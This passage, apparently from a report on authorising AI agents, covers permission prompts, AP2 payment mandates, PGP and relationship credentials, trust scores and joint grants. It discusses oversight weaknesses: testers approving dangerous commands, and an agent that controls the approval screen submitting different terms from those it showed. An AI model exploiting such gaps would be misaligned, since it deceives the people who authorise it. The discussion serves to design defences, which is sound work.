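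No participant shared exactly the necessary data every time. When participants wrongly believed the tool needed a piece of data, they shared it 78.2 per cent of the time. Even when they correctly judged a piece of data unnecessary, they shared it more than a third of the time.

Wu and colleagues then gave OpenAI's o3-mini model each person's earlier answers, some background about the person, and predictions based on people with similar preferences. The model correctly predicted 85.1 per cent of 7,563 test answers of "always" or "never". About 69 per cent of these answers were "always", so a program that shared everything would have been right that often. Without any earlier answers from the person, the model did slightly worse than that, at 66.9 per cent. With one to four earlier answers, it scored 77.7 per cent.

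When Wu and colleagues kept only the model's high-confidence predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent. But these predictions covered only 25.9 per cent of cases, so people would still have to decide the rest. Without the confidence filter, the model would have shared 15.2 per cent of the data that people had refused to share.

These scores measure agreement with what people said, and people often shared too much. A perfect predictor of Alice would repeat her mistakes.

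A prediction is also not a decision by Alice. Zhou and Zhang say that information can be used in an authorisation decision without granting any authority. Alice's agent could use a prediction to draft the policy or to choose which questions to ask her. If it recorded a predicted "yes" as her permission, the record would be false unless she had already authorised it to decide such cases for her.

### How often people read what they approve

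The alternative is to keep asking Alice, which works only if she reads the questions. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high rate does not prove that users approve without reading. But 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer.

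A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

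Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when they have something to lose. Low stakes do not explain the decline during sessions as easily, since the stakes stayed the same, but testers who click quickly may also be the ones who reach 50 requests.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, so it was much better than the testers at catching danger. But the check cannot give permission for an action. It lets an action through when it finds nothing to block, and Alice may know nothing about that action.

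Users are more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those that Claude presents for approval. They may reject plans for reasons other than safety, such as disliking the proposed design, but this is still a reason to ask Alice to review one complete policy before Bob's agent starts and to save later questions for unusual requests.

### Showing that Alice took the decision

Suppose Alice reads the policy and approves it. The microscope facility may want evidence that she did this herself, because her agent could have clicked the approval button instead.

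One form of evidence is a passkey, a private key that her phone or computer uses only after she unlocks it with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN. Her agent may be able to click everything on her screen, but it can't supply her fingerprint or face. A PIN is weaker because anyone who learns it can use it. The service also has to link the passkey step to the terms, because an ordinary passkey sign-in proves only that someone signed in.

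A signature over the exact terms of a decision can tie a person's approval to those terms. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), who are executives of ChainIT, describe in *Provable Authority* how two people might approve a payment on a screen that does not match the file the bank later receives. ChainIT offers a system to prevent this. It computes a hash from the payment's details, including the payee, amount, currency, fees and validity period, and ties the human approval to that hash, so the approval no longer matches if any detail changes.

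If Alice's agent controls the approval screen, it could show her 200 euros and submit 2,000 for signing. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), therefore requires a "trusted surface", a display that runs predictable code without a language model. It shows Alice the terms, checks that she is the user, and produces the signed grant. A stored copy of what it displayed would also help in a dispute. However, her agent writes the terms, so the trusted surface may accurately display terms that don't match what she wanted.

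| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open about understanding | What it leaves open about free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey or biometric step | Someone able to unlock Alice's device took part | Whether she read anything | Whether somebody made her unlock it |
| Record of the display | These words appeared on the screen | Whether she read them and knew what they would allow | Whether she had a realistic way to refuse |
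| Signature over the exact text | Nobody has changed the terms since the signing | Whether the terms match what she wanted | Whether she signed willingly |

In Anthropic's experiment, a perfect record of the display would have shown the dangerous command on the screens of all 910 testers who approved it. If Alice had to type the spending limit herself, that would be slightly better evidence that she had noticed it. Evidence that she chose freely would have to come from outside the credential, for example from colleagues who know whether her head of department pressured her to sign.

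AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key, instead of Alice signing with hers. A verifier that accepts this signature relies on the company's claim that Alice approved.

### A purchase with Alice present

Purchases have the most complete specification, AP2, which Google announced in September 2025 and has since donated to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that develops passkey standards. AP2's signed grants are called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it, including the credential provider, which supplies the card or account details.

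Suppose Alice's own agent is about to book a 600-euro microscope session while she is at her desk. The facility signs a description of the order and sends it to the agent. The agent prepares two "closed" mandates, which apply only to this final order, and Alice approves them on the trusted surface.

| Mandate | Field | Content for this booking |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | `vct` | The type and version of the mandate |
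| Checkout | `checkout_jwt` | The order, with the facility's signature |
| Checkout | `checkout_hash` | A hash of the signed order |
| Payment | `vct` | The type and version of the mandate |
| Payment | `transaction_id` | A hash of the same order, which ties the payment to it |
| Payment | `payee` | The facility |
| Payment | `payment_amount` | 60000 and EUR, because AP2 counts in cents |
| Payment | `payment_instrument` | The card or account that pays |
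| Payment | `pisp` (optional) | A company that starts a bank payment for Alice |
| Payment | `execution_date` (optional) | The payment date, unless it is immediate |
| Payment | `risk_data` (optional) | Signs of possible fraud that the trusted surface recorded |
| Both | `iat`, `exp` (optional) | When the mandate begins to exist and when it expires |

The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token. The agent then gives this token and the checkout mandate to the facility. The facility confirms that the hash matches its own order and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. Finally, the facility and the processor each sign a receipt.

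The order and its price stay linked throughout. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a set of rules for online orders that can use AP2, requires the checkout mandate to include the merchant's signature. According to UCP, the buyer-side signature then also covers the merchant's signature.

When Alice is present, this adds fairly little to ordinary online shopping. AP2 acknowledges that a traditional checkout could often replace it.

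### A purchase made later without her

If Alice would rather leave her agent looking for a free session overnight, she signs two "open" mandates that contain conditions instead of a final order. The agent must first repeat back its interpretation of what she wants it to buy, and she confirms this with a fingerprint or something similar.

| Mandate | Field or condition | Possible content |
|---|---|---|
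| Both | `vct` | The type and version, marked as open |
| Both | `cnf` | The public key of the agent that may use the mandate |
| Both | `iat`, `exp` | The creation and expiry times |
| Checkout | Line items | One session, on either of two listed microscopes |
| Checkout | Allowed merchants | The facility |
| Payment | Allowed payees | The facility |
| Payment | Allowed payment instruments | The card for Alice's research budget |
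| Payment | Allowed payment initiators | None needed for a card payment |
| Payment | Amount range | At most 600 euros |
| Payment | Agent recurrence | How often the agent may reuse the mandate, if at all |
| Payment | Budget | At most 2,000 euros over all uses |
| Payment | Execution date | No later than 31 March |
| Payment | Reference | The open checkout mandate that this payment belongs to |

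An open payment mandate can also set any field of the closed mandate in advance. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task.

When the agent finds a session, the facility signs the order as before. The agent fills in the closed mandates and signs them with its own key, then sends the open and closed versions together. The facility checks the order against Alice's checkout conditions, and the credential provider checks the payment against her payment conditions. Each sees only the conditions it needs. If the facility cannot tell whether the order meets her conditions, it can require Alice to come back and approve the final order.

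The budget condition caps the total over several bookings, unlike the price limit in the KeyNote example. According to AP2, checking this condition requires tracking earlier uses of the mandate.

The conditions on goods are less flexible. Alice can list two microscopes by their identifiers, but she can't permit "whichever instrument suits the samples". She also can't list three sessions in one checkout mandate and have her agent order them one at a time. AP2 leaves ordering in stages to future extensions, which would need a way to prevent duplicate orders.

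### Using a mandate twice or in the wrong place

A mandate with a valid signature can still be used to pay for the wrong thing. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) identifies two gaps in what appears to be an earlier version of AP2. One is that AP2 did not require the verifier to ensure that a mandate was used only once. Suppose the facility takes a payment but its confirmation gets lost on the way to Alice's agent. The agent tries again with the same mandate, which has not expired, and Alice pays twice even though no thief was involved.

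The other gap concerns context, because AP2 did not strictly require a check at the time of payment that the money was going to the merchant named in the mandate. If many merchants use the same payment processor, a mandate to pay the microscope facility might be used to pay another of them.

The paper's remedy is a separate verifier that checks each mandate at the moment of payment. It can record each one-time identifier and reject any that appears again. It can also compare the merchant in the mandate with the one about to receive the money.

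Version 0.2 partly closes the second gap, because the payment mandate must name the payee and include the hash of one signed order. It addresses reuse by forbidding the shopping agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. It is strange to rely on the agent to follow this rule, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The checks AP2 lists for merchants and credential providers do not include a general search for earlier uses of a mandate, although the conditions on recurring payments need one.

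Blackburn and colleagues make the payment system responsible instead. Their system sets aside the money before approving a payment, so two simultaneous requests cannot both draw on the same 600 euros. It then issues a single-use credential for that exact payment.

Card companies have their own schemes. According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed web requests to show a merchant that an agent is authentic. It has a narrower purpose than AP2, which also records what the user authorised. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, is closer to AP2. The Universal Commerce Protocol Blog reports that the FIDO Alliance has received both AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

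### Why cooperation is harder to encode

Shops had already made many of the terms of a purchase precise before AI agents existed. Products have identifiers, and a price is a single number. The merchant can sign an order that lists exactly what the buyer will get, and payment companies check transactions and handle disputes. If the microscope booking is a mistake, the facility may be able to refund it.

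Nobody can sign an equivalent order for the help that Bob's agent will give, because the agent may not know what the analysis needs until it has opened the data. A refund also doesn't help if the dataset goes to the wrong person.

AP2 lets people add new conditions if they supply a unique name, a data format and an evaluation procedure for each. "Read only" could meet these requirements. For "useful to the study", Alice would need a procedure that gives the same answer she would. She might ask a language model to judge, but AP2 requires verifiers to use deterministic code, so they could not rely on the model's judgement.

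AP2 also leaves out the problem that Alice started with, which is how the agent determines what the user wants. The specification has the agent write the mandates after it has done this. The omission hardly matters for one of AP2's examples, an instruction to buy certain shoes when the price drops below 100 dollars. It matters much more for "help with the study", where most of the work is determining what the user wants.

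Finally, AP2 is designed for one user and that user's agent, and does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. Alice could perhaps put the key of Bob's agent in the `cnf` field, but no field in the mandate would show that the key belonged to Bob's agent or how Bob was connected to Alice.

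## Credentials that record relationships between people

Alice could record her connection to Bob by signing a statement about him. People have signed statements about each other's keys since the early 1990s with PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), Phil Zimmermann's program for encrypting and signing email. Several groups are now trying to record relationships in a similar way.

### What a PGP signature asserted

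PGP has no central authority to confirm whose key is whose, so its users confirm this for each other. Alice meets Bob, looks at his passport, and checks the fingerprint of his key (a short string computed from the key) against the one he has printed out. She then signs a record that ties the key to his name. Other people can use her signature to decide whether the key is Bob's. The network of these signatures is called the web of trust.

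Alice also has to tell her software how carefully each person checks keys before signing them. She can trust them fully, marginally or not at all in this respect, and her ratings stay on her own computer. By default, GnuPG, the free version of PGP that Linux developers use, accepts a key if it meets two conditions:

- Alice has signed the key, or one fully trusted person has, or three marginally trusted people have. The signers' own keys must be valid too.
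- The path of signatures from Alice's key to this one has no more than five steps.

Suppose Carol emails Alice a key that Bob has signed. If Alice fully trusts Bob to check keys, her software accepts it. If she trusts him only marginally, the key also needs signatures from two other people she trusts marginally. The software doesn't test whether the signers checked independently, so it would accept a key signed by three marginally trusted people who had all glanced at the same forged passport.

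PGP lets Alice publish her belief that a key is Bob's. It also records her belief that he checks other people's keys properly, but keeps that record on her computer. It has no way to record that she thinks he is a good person to share a dataset with.

### Why the web of trust stayed small

Key signing was slow and awkward. At signing parties, people compared long strings of digits and letters and checked each other's driving licences, then signed the keys at home by typing commands into a terminal. Many never used the keys again. The signatures also tended to form small, unconnected clusters, so the software often couldn't validate a stranger's key.

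Distributing the signatures also became a problem. In *Maintaining the kernel's web of trust*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, pabs (2019) mentioned proposals to restore web-of-trust support to the public key servers. Another reader replied that there was then no suitable way to distribute keys.

Linux kernel developers kept using the web of trust by running their own collection of keys. According to its documentation, *Kernel developer PGP keyring*, a new key needs at least one signature from someone already in the collection, so that anyone can trace it back to Linus Torvalds, the head maintainer. *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, published by the Linux Foundation's LF Decentralized Trust, says two signatures are needed. One employee, Konstantin Ryabitsev, maintains the collection by hand, which would be hard to justify for hundreds of smaller projects. The signatures also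 have to be public to be useful, so anyone can see who has vouched for whom.

A 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include, made this look inadequate. The attacker made useful contributions for two to three years, became a maintainer, and then added malicious code. An engineer discovered it by chance while investigating a performance problem. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, wanted developers to be able to prove that they were real people with real relationships, without a central identity database.

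### The First Person Project's relationship credential

The First Person Project, which began as a volunteer effort, proposes to record relationships in signed statements that people issue to each other. OpenVTC's *The First Person Network* describes the vision in the project's white paper as identity that people assert themselves and build through relationships, rather than receive from a platform or institution. The white paper came out in September 2025, the same month a working group at Trust over IP, a Linux Foundation standards project, began writing the specifications.

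The central element is the verifiable relationship credential (VRC). Alice and Bob would create theirs in four steps.

1. Alice shows a QR code on her phone and Bob scans it.
2. Each phone creates a new identifier for this relationship only and sends it to the other. These are decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which people can create without a central registry. Each one leads to a document with the owner's current public key, so Bob can replace his key and keep the identifier.
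3. The phones use the keys to set up a private channel.
4. Alice signs a credential about Bob, and Bob signs one about Alice.

Alice's credential might look like this, leaving out two links to definitions of the terms:

```
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "DTGCredential",
           "RelationshipCredential"],
  "issuer": "did:example:alice-to-bob",
  "validFrom": "2027-02-01T10:00:00Z",
  "validUntil": "2027-12-31T23:59:59Z",
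  "credentialSubject": { "id": "did:example:bob-to-alice" },
  "proof": { "type": "DataIntegrityProof",
             "proofValue": "Alice's signature" }
}
```

The relationship credential contains an issuer, a subject, two dates and a signature. It doesn't record the joint study, or even that Bob is a colleague. In spring 2025, supporters of the idea still imagined that Alice would add a label such as "collaborator", the place where she and Bob met and a note of what they discussed. The working group's current draft, version 0.3, moves such details into other credentials. The draft's reference code (*dtg_credentials/lib.rs* on Docs.rs) rejects a relationship credential if Alice adds a "label" field to its subject.

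OpenVTC's *DTG Credential Types* lists the alternatives.

| What Alice and Bob might want to record | Where the draft puts it | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| They have a relationship | A pair of relationship credentials | Alice and Bob, one each |
| Bob is careful with data | Endorsement credential | Alice |
| They connected in person at a project meeting | Witness credential, which can include a hash of the relationship credential | Someone who was there |
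| Bob also uses a certain public name | Persona credential | Bob |

Alice's credential is a genuine signed statement, but it isn't enough on its own to verify the relationship. OpenVTC's *DTG Credential Specification (ToIP DTGWG)* reports that since 30 April 2026 the draft has required a pair of credentials for verification, one in each direction. Before that, a single credential could represent a one-way link.

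It is less clear what the pair asserts. OpenVTC's *Relationship Credential (VRC)* glosses Alice's half as "I trust Bob", but also says that the meaning is whatever real-world context the two people bring to it. At a meeting recorded in W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic Weekly 2026-01-20* (2026), Drummond Reed, who co-chairs the working group, described the credential more modestly, as essentially two identifiers, a date and a signature. Reed's description is safer for a program to rely on, because two people who scan a QR code at a conference may have only just met.

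### Pairing relationships with proof of personhood

A stranger who receives Alice's credential can't tell whether she exists, because Bob could have invented her and signed the credential himself. The First Person Project therefore pairs VRCs with personhood credentials, which let someone prove they are human without revealing anything else about their identity. Researchers from MIT, OpenAI, Microsoft and elsewhere proposed personhood credentials in 2024. MIT News' *3 Questions* interviews two of them, including Tobin South, who also worked on the delegation tokens in section 4.

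In the working group's draft, a personhood credential is an ordinary membership credential from a community that admits only real people and gives each of them exactly one membership. According to OpenVTC's *Personhood Credential (PHC)*, the credential needs no extra field, and a label inside it is only a hint. A registry records which communities follow these rules. Communities can check applicants, for example, by meeting them in person, making a video call or asking existing members to vouch for them.

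Suppose Alice and Bob both belong to a microscopy society that meets this standard. Bob can then prove that he has a relationship credential, that he belongs to the society, and that the credential's issuer does too. He uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A verifier that accepts the society's rules learns that two real people have connected, but not who they are.

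In January 2026, Reed said that VRCs would count towards the trust graph, the network of these relationships, only if both people could prove personhood. A revision on 8 May made proof of personhood less central. Any two people can now use a VRC without sharing a community, though it provides no evidence that either of them is a person.

Personhood credentials add very little for Alice and Bob, who have worked together and know that neither is a bot. The credentials matter when someone else has to decide how much weight to give their relationship.

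### How Alice's agent could find a shared contact

Carol is a better test because Alice has never met her. Suppose Carol's agent contacts Alice's agent and presents a relationship credential that Bob issued about Carol. Alice's agent already has one that Bob issued about Alice.

If Bob followed the default and created a new identifier for each relationship, the two credentials have different issuers, and Alice's agent can't tell that both came from Bob. The draft also lets him issue them under the identifier he uses in the microscopy society. If he issued both that way, the agent can match them, then check that Carol controls the identifier in hers. The agent then has good evidence that someone Alice knows has a relationship with Carol.

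The agent could report this to Alice, along with any endorsement from Bob and the date of each credential. Several paths through different acquaintances would be stronger evidence if the acquaintances formed their views independently. For the reasons in section 2, Alice would still have to decide separately whether to trust Carol because Bob does.

### What the credential permits

Suppose Alice also signs an endorsement that reads, "I know Bob and have worked with him." If Bob's agent presents both credentials to the microscope facility, it still can't charge anything to her budget. A credential like this has an effect only if the verifier has a rule that uses it.

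| Verifier | Its rule | What Alice's credentials do for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope facility | A charge needs permission from whoever controls the budget | Nothing |
| Data store | Only agents with a grant from Alice may read the dataset | Nothing |
| Alice's agent | Ask Alice about unexpected requests from her contacts and decline those from strangers | Alice gets a question about his request |
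| A software project's website | A new contributor must prove personhood and have a relationship credential from an existing contributor | He may get access, if Alice is a contributor |

LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a 2025 demonstration with a rule similar to the last one. At an event, Bob issues a relationship credential to a developer called Alice. She then shows it to a project's website with her personhood credential to get confirmed contributor access. Another project could instead require relationships with at least three of its core developers.

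Reed made the same separation when discussing AI agents. A person can exchange relationship credentials with an agent and prove that they control it, but Reed said that deciding what the agent may do is another subject.

Relationship credentials could still help with the problem at the end of section 4, where a stranger at Bob's university sends a request through a properly registered agent. Alice's agent could require a delegation signed with the key for Bob's identifier in her VRC. The stranger doesn't have this key, so his request would fail even if he had the same name as Bob.

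For this purpose, Alice could just save Bob's key in her contacts, since her agent doesn't need a signed credential to remember something she has told it. A signed credential becomes useful when another party, such as a data store or a colleague's agent, has to check whom Alice knows. It can show that Alice and Bob are connected, but they still have to agree separately on what their agents may do together.

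### Use so far

The largest trial described so far took place in February 2026 at the Summit on Human Agency in California, where about 200 people used a phone app called H2H Connect. LF Decentralized Trust counted over 650 new connections between people and over 250 between people and AI agents in one day. Affinidi, which made the app, reports 251 "peer-to-peer" connections and 148 relationship credentials in *The Linux Kernel Trusts Your Code. Should It Trust You?* Affinidi may have mislabeled the 251 connections, which could be the ones between people and agents.

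If the 148 credentials were counted singly, they make at most 74 complete pairs. The app's users had no training, so the trial is decent evidence that the exchange is easy enough. Neither account mentions anyone later relying on one of the credentials to make a decision.

Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built a prototype wallet that can issue VRCs with statements from witnesses. The lab's *ASML Presents at the Linux Foundation Summit Week* (2026) credits two lab engineers, Brendan Miller and Alberto Leon, with drafting the VRC specification. *Verifiable Trust Circles (VTCs) using VC Proof Sets* (Herman, 2026) proposes replacing both personhood and relationship credentials with a single type of credential that several people sign together.

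The new system was still a proposal for the Linux kernel in autumn 2026. In *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, the abstract of a talk for a Linux conference on 7 October, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) wrote that the kernel still used PGP and promised to demonstrate that the replacement was ready. Affinidi had earlier described its version, Linux ID, as "still being explored". When Leemhuis posted the plan on the kernel developers' social network, someone asked whether it was just the thirty-year-old web of trust again.

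The new system addresses several of the old one's faults. Scanning a code is easier than comparing fingerprints, people can replace keys without starting again, and relationships don't have to be public. But developers will have a reason to collect credentials only if projects accept them, and projects have little reason to accept them until developers have some. The kernel is a sensible place to start because its developers already need signatures from each other.

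### Trust scores for agents

A trust score is a number that a third party assigns to an agent, based mainly on the agent's past behavior. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes a format for such scores as part of AGTP, a proposed protocol for agents. The specification is an early individual draft, with several parts still to come.

Hood's scores run from 0, for an agent known to be untrustworthy, to 1. New agents should start between 0.4 and 0.6. The issuer signs both the score and the time it was calculated. Hood recommends accepting scores up to 24 hours old for reading data but only 30 seconds old for purchases. An issuer can also show separate scores for qualities such as the agent's origin and past behaviour. In Hood's example, an agent scores 0.95 for origin, 0.80 for evidence about its software, 0.70 for behaviour and 0.85 for compliance, and its overall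 score is 0.78. The plain average would be about 0.83, but issuers can choose how to weight the parts.

Hood compares this to credit rating. A credit bureau collects evidence about a borrower, calculates a score by a secret formula and sells it to lenders, who make their own decisions. Hood wants to standardise the format of agents' scores but let each provider choose its own formula, so two providers could give the same agent different scores without either making a mistake. Hood also invites existing credit bureaus to take part.

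The analogy with credit scores works well for a shop that deals with thousands of unfamiliar agents, because a lender also uses a score when it doesn't know the borrower. But lenders mostly agree that a bad outcome is a missed payment, while agents can fail in different ways. An agent that books microscopes reliably may be poor at keeping data confidential, and a single score combines the two.

Alice's credential records a relationship between two people, so it still applies if Bob replaces his agent. The new agent's score starts at around 0.5, but Alice knows Bob as well as before. An agent with a score of 0.95 may belong to somebody she has never heard of. Hood's neutral score is also ambiguous, because 0.5 could mean either no history or a mixed one. Subjective logic was meant to solve this problem, and marking a component as having no data, which the draft allows, would help.

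Scores do have one clear advantage. Bob holds the credentials that people issue about him and can choose which to show. If eight colleagues praise his work and two complain, he will naturally present the eight, but a score provider can include the complaints without his consent. This gives the provider a lot of power, and Hood hopes that credit bureaus would bring their dispute procedures with them.

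### Invented people and real conspirators

Software can generate identifiers for free, so one person can create fifty fake colleagues who all have relationships with each other. Engineers call this a Sybil attack. Personhood credentials limit these attacks because each member of a community gets one credential and each pair of members can prove only one relationship in that community.

The limit applies within a single community. Reed expects an average person to have perhaps a dozen personhood credentials, from communities such as employers and universities. If a verifier accepts credentials from all twelve and the proofs hide the holder's identity, one person could look like twelve. A verifier can avoid this by accepting credentials from only one community, but that excludes everyone outside it.

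Personhood credentials don't stop real people from agreeing to lie for each other. They also might not have stopped the XZ attacker, who earned trust through years of useful work. A government could give such a person a real passport and real colleagues. Affinidi's chief executive, Glenn Gore, accepts that the system only makes attacks harder. That is a fair reply, since an attacker would need more accomplices and more time, but nobody has measured how much harder attacks become.

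### Who can see the graph

A list of everyone Alice knows could reveal a job application, an illness or a journalist's source. In 2023, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin considered proof of personhood based on social graphs. According to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Weekly 2025-08-12* (2025), he preferred it to the alternatives but saw privacy as one of its weak points. Reed replied that Buterin was thinking of blockchains, and that private identifiers and credentials on people's own devices would solve the problem.

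Using a separate identifier for each relationship stops outsiders from linking them. The draft also recommends zero-knowledge proofs by default. In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) define mathematically what such a system should guarantee, including that nobody can link a person's activities in different contexts, and construct efficient proofs that achieve it. A month before their paper appeared, Reed still called this one of the remaining hard problems.

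However, finding a shared contact depends on linking. Alice's agent recognised Bob because he used the same identifier with her and with Carol. If the proof hid his identity, Alice would learn only that some member of the society knows Carol, which is much less helpful than knowing it is Bob. People will have to give up some privacy whenever they want a particular acquaintance's word to count. Bob should also have some say in whether Carol presents his credential, because it reveals a relationship that is his as well as hers.

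### Pressure, cheap praise and labels

If relationship credentials become useful, people will ask for them. Alice might find it awkward to refuse one to her head of department, and Bob might be hurt if she let his expire. PGP users sometimes signed keys out of politeness. The bare credential in the current draft eases this social pressure because it commits Alice to very little. She can accept a connection and never write an endorsement. This stops helping if verifiers begin to treat a missing endorsement as a bad sign.

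The working group has a task force on such harms. The group's page, Trust Over IP's *Decentralized Trust Graph Working Group*, lists target dates between April and June 2026 for the technical specifications, but none for the risk assessment or the requirements for preventing harm to people.

Alice also loses nothing by writing an endorsement, so she can praise everyone. A verifier could give less weight to people who endorse hundreds of others, or stop accepting recommendations from someone whose candidates turn out badly. The second rule gives Alice a reason to be careful, but it requires a record of how her candidates turned out, which brings back some of the problems of scoring. It might also make her reluctant to recommend a promising newcomer. Reed says the trust graph by itself is not a reputation system, doesn't propose a global one, and lets communities use endorsements as they see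 fit.

The last difficulty is that people may use the same label differently. Alice may call someone a "collaborator" only if they have written papers together, while Carol may use the word for anyone on the same mailing list. No specification for the content of an endorsement exists yet, so the reference code accepts anything, and each community is supposed to define its own. This could work within the microscopy society, but a data store at another university would need to know the society's definitions. Alice can make her endorsement easier to interpret by stating facts, for example that she and Bob have published two papers together and that he returned her last dataset on time. A program can check these facts against a rule more easily than it can interpret "trusted peer", and Bob would know exactly what she had signed.

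## What two people would have to sign for their agents to cooperate

Relationship credentials can show that Alice and Bob are connected, but not what each lets the other's agent do. For that they need a joint authorisation, in which both give matching permissions for their agents to cooperate on stated terms. No standard format seems to exist, so Alice and Bob would have to assemble the authorisation from parts.

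Most of the permissions so far have been from Alice to Bob. Suppose that in return Bob lets Alice's agent see when he is free and read the results of the analysis, which his university stores.

### The parts they need

| What cooperation needs | Closest existing credential | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A link between each person and their own agent | An ID token for the agent | Nothing, if the other side accepts the issuer |
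| A grant from each person to their own agent | A delegation token or an AP2 mandate | Little, for purchases and named files |
| A permission from each person for the other's agent | An SPKI certificate or a capability | Reliable evidence that the agent really acts for the other person |
| Matching terms | AP2's hash of an order, which ties two mandates together | Anything similar for an agreement between two people |
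| Current status | A short expiry time, or an address where a verifier can ask | A rule for what happens to one permission when the other ends |

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) covers the first two rows with separate records. An ownership record ties an agent to the person responsible for it, and a delegation record lets the agent act for a limited time. In the paper's example, a user signs a credential that lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two dates. Because the agent's owner is the one who signs, this design suits Alice's grant to her own agent but not her permission for Bob's agent.

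When Bob's agent reads the dataset, its authority comes from both Bob, who sent it, and Alice, who controls the data. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation between agents can branch and merge like this instead of forming a single chain. A format that records only one chain has no natural way to include the second person's authority.

### Three ways to put them together

Alice and Bob could sign *matching grants*. They write the terms down once, and each signs a grant that covers the things they control and includes a hash of the terms. A verifier hashes the text it has received and compares the result with the hashes in the two grants. If all three match, Alice and Bob have both signed grants that refer to that text.

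They could instead sign one *joint agreement*, as people do with a paper contract, and no part of it would take effect until both had signed. *Overlaying Governance* includes an abstract version called group delegation, which is valid only if several principals authorise it, for example two out of three.

A *relationship rule* needs no joint document. Alice tells her agent that it may show when she is free to the agents of people with whom she has a current relationship credential, and Bob gives his agent his own rule. This takes very little work, but the microscope facility can't see a rule on Alice's computer, so it would still need a signed grant before charging her budget.

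### An example of matching grants

The record below is an illustration, and no specification defines this format.

```
ILLUSTRATION ONLY

Terms (one text, and both people keep a copy)
  study:       joint study, version 1
  a1:          Bob's agent may read the dataset inside
               Alice's data store, without downloading it
  a2:          Bob's agent may view the study's calendar
               and add meetings
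  a3:          Bob's agent may book microscope time,
               2,000 euros in total
  b1:          Alice's agent may see when Bob is free
  b2:          Alice's agent may read the analysis results
  valid:       1 February to 31 March

Alice's grant
  issuer:      Alice's key
  principal:   Bob's key
  agents:      any agent with a current delegation from
               Bob's key for this study
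  gives:       a1, a2, a3
  requires:    a grant of b1 and b2 from Bob's key,
               with the same terms hash
  terms hash:  7c1e...
  pass on:     only to Bob's own agents
  status:      https://status.alice-uni.example/study-1
  signature:   Alice's signature over all of the above
```

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| principal | Alice permits Bob, so she doesn't have to sign again when he changes agents |
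| agents | The verifier must also see Bob's signed delegation to the agent that is asking |
| requires | Alice's grant has no effect until Bob has signed his |
| terms hash | Nobody can swap in a different text later |
| pass on | Bob may not authorise Carol's agent |
| status | The verifier can ask whether Alice has withdrawn the grant |

Bob's grant gives b1 and b2 and requires a1, a2 and a3 from Alice. Each grant refers to the terms rather than to the other grant, so either person can sign first. If each had to contain a hash of the other, neither could be completed.

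Adding a single space to a text changes its hash. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* deals with this problem for descriptions of agents by putting the text into a standard form before signing, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces. Alice and Bob could do the same to remove differences in layout, but "microscope time" and "instrument time" would still give different hashes.

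Alice and Bob should sign the terms themselves, though their agents could draft them. Lee and Lee (2026) argue in *Subjects, Not Authors* that an agent should be subject to a policy but never its author, since otherwise it could write the rules that bind it. By "author" they mean whoever makes the text binding, so an agent may write a draft if a person has to approve it.

### A new agent, a third person and different wording

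| What happens | Matching grants | Joint agreement | Relationship rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob replaces his agent | Bob signs a new delegation and Alice does nothing | The same, unless the agreement names the old agent's key | Nothing changes, if Alice's agent recognises Bob's key |
| Carol's agent wants to join | Carol exchanges grants with Alice and with Bob | All three sign a new version | The rule may admit Carol without anyone asking Alice |
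| Alice and Bob describe the terms differently | The hashes differ and the verifier refuses | They have to settle the wording before both can sign | Possibly nobody notices |

The first test gets harder if Bob's new agent starts helper agents. According to *A2A Trust* (2026), an early IETF draft, no current standard defines how a service can verify that one agent legitimately started another. Bob could sign a delegation for each helper, but this is impractical if the helpers last only a few seconds.

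Carol's case also shows how the signing work grows as more people join. If everyone signs a separate grant for everyone else, three people need six grants and forty people need 1,560. A joint agreement needs only forty signatures for forty people, but all of them have to sign again whenever the terms change. The relationship rule scales best, but it also leads most easily to the mistake Christianson warned about. If Alice's rule accepts anyone to whom Bob has issued a credential, Bob effectively decides whom she trusts.

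All three constructions fail if Alice and Bob use the same word for different things. Suppose they both sign b2, but Alice thinks "results" includes the intermediate files and Bob thinks it means only the final figures. The hashes match and the signatures are valid even though Alice and Bob disagree about what they signed.

Matching grants seem best for the dataset, the calendar and the money, because one person controls each of these and can withdraw it separately. A joint agreement makes more sense for things Alice and Bob own together, such as the finished analysis. A relationship rule is good enough for showing people when Alice is free, where a mistake would do little harm.

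### Deciding whose agents may make contact

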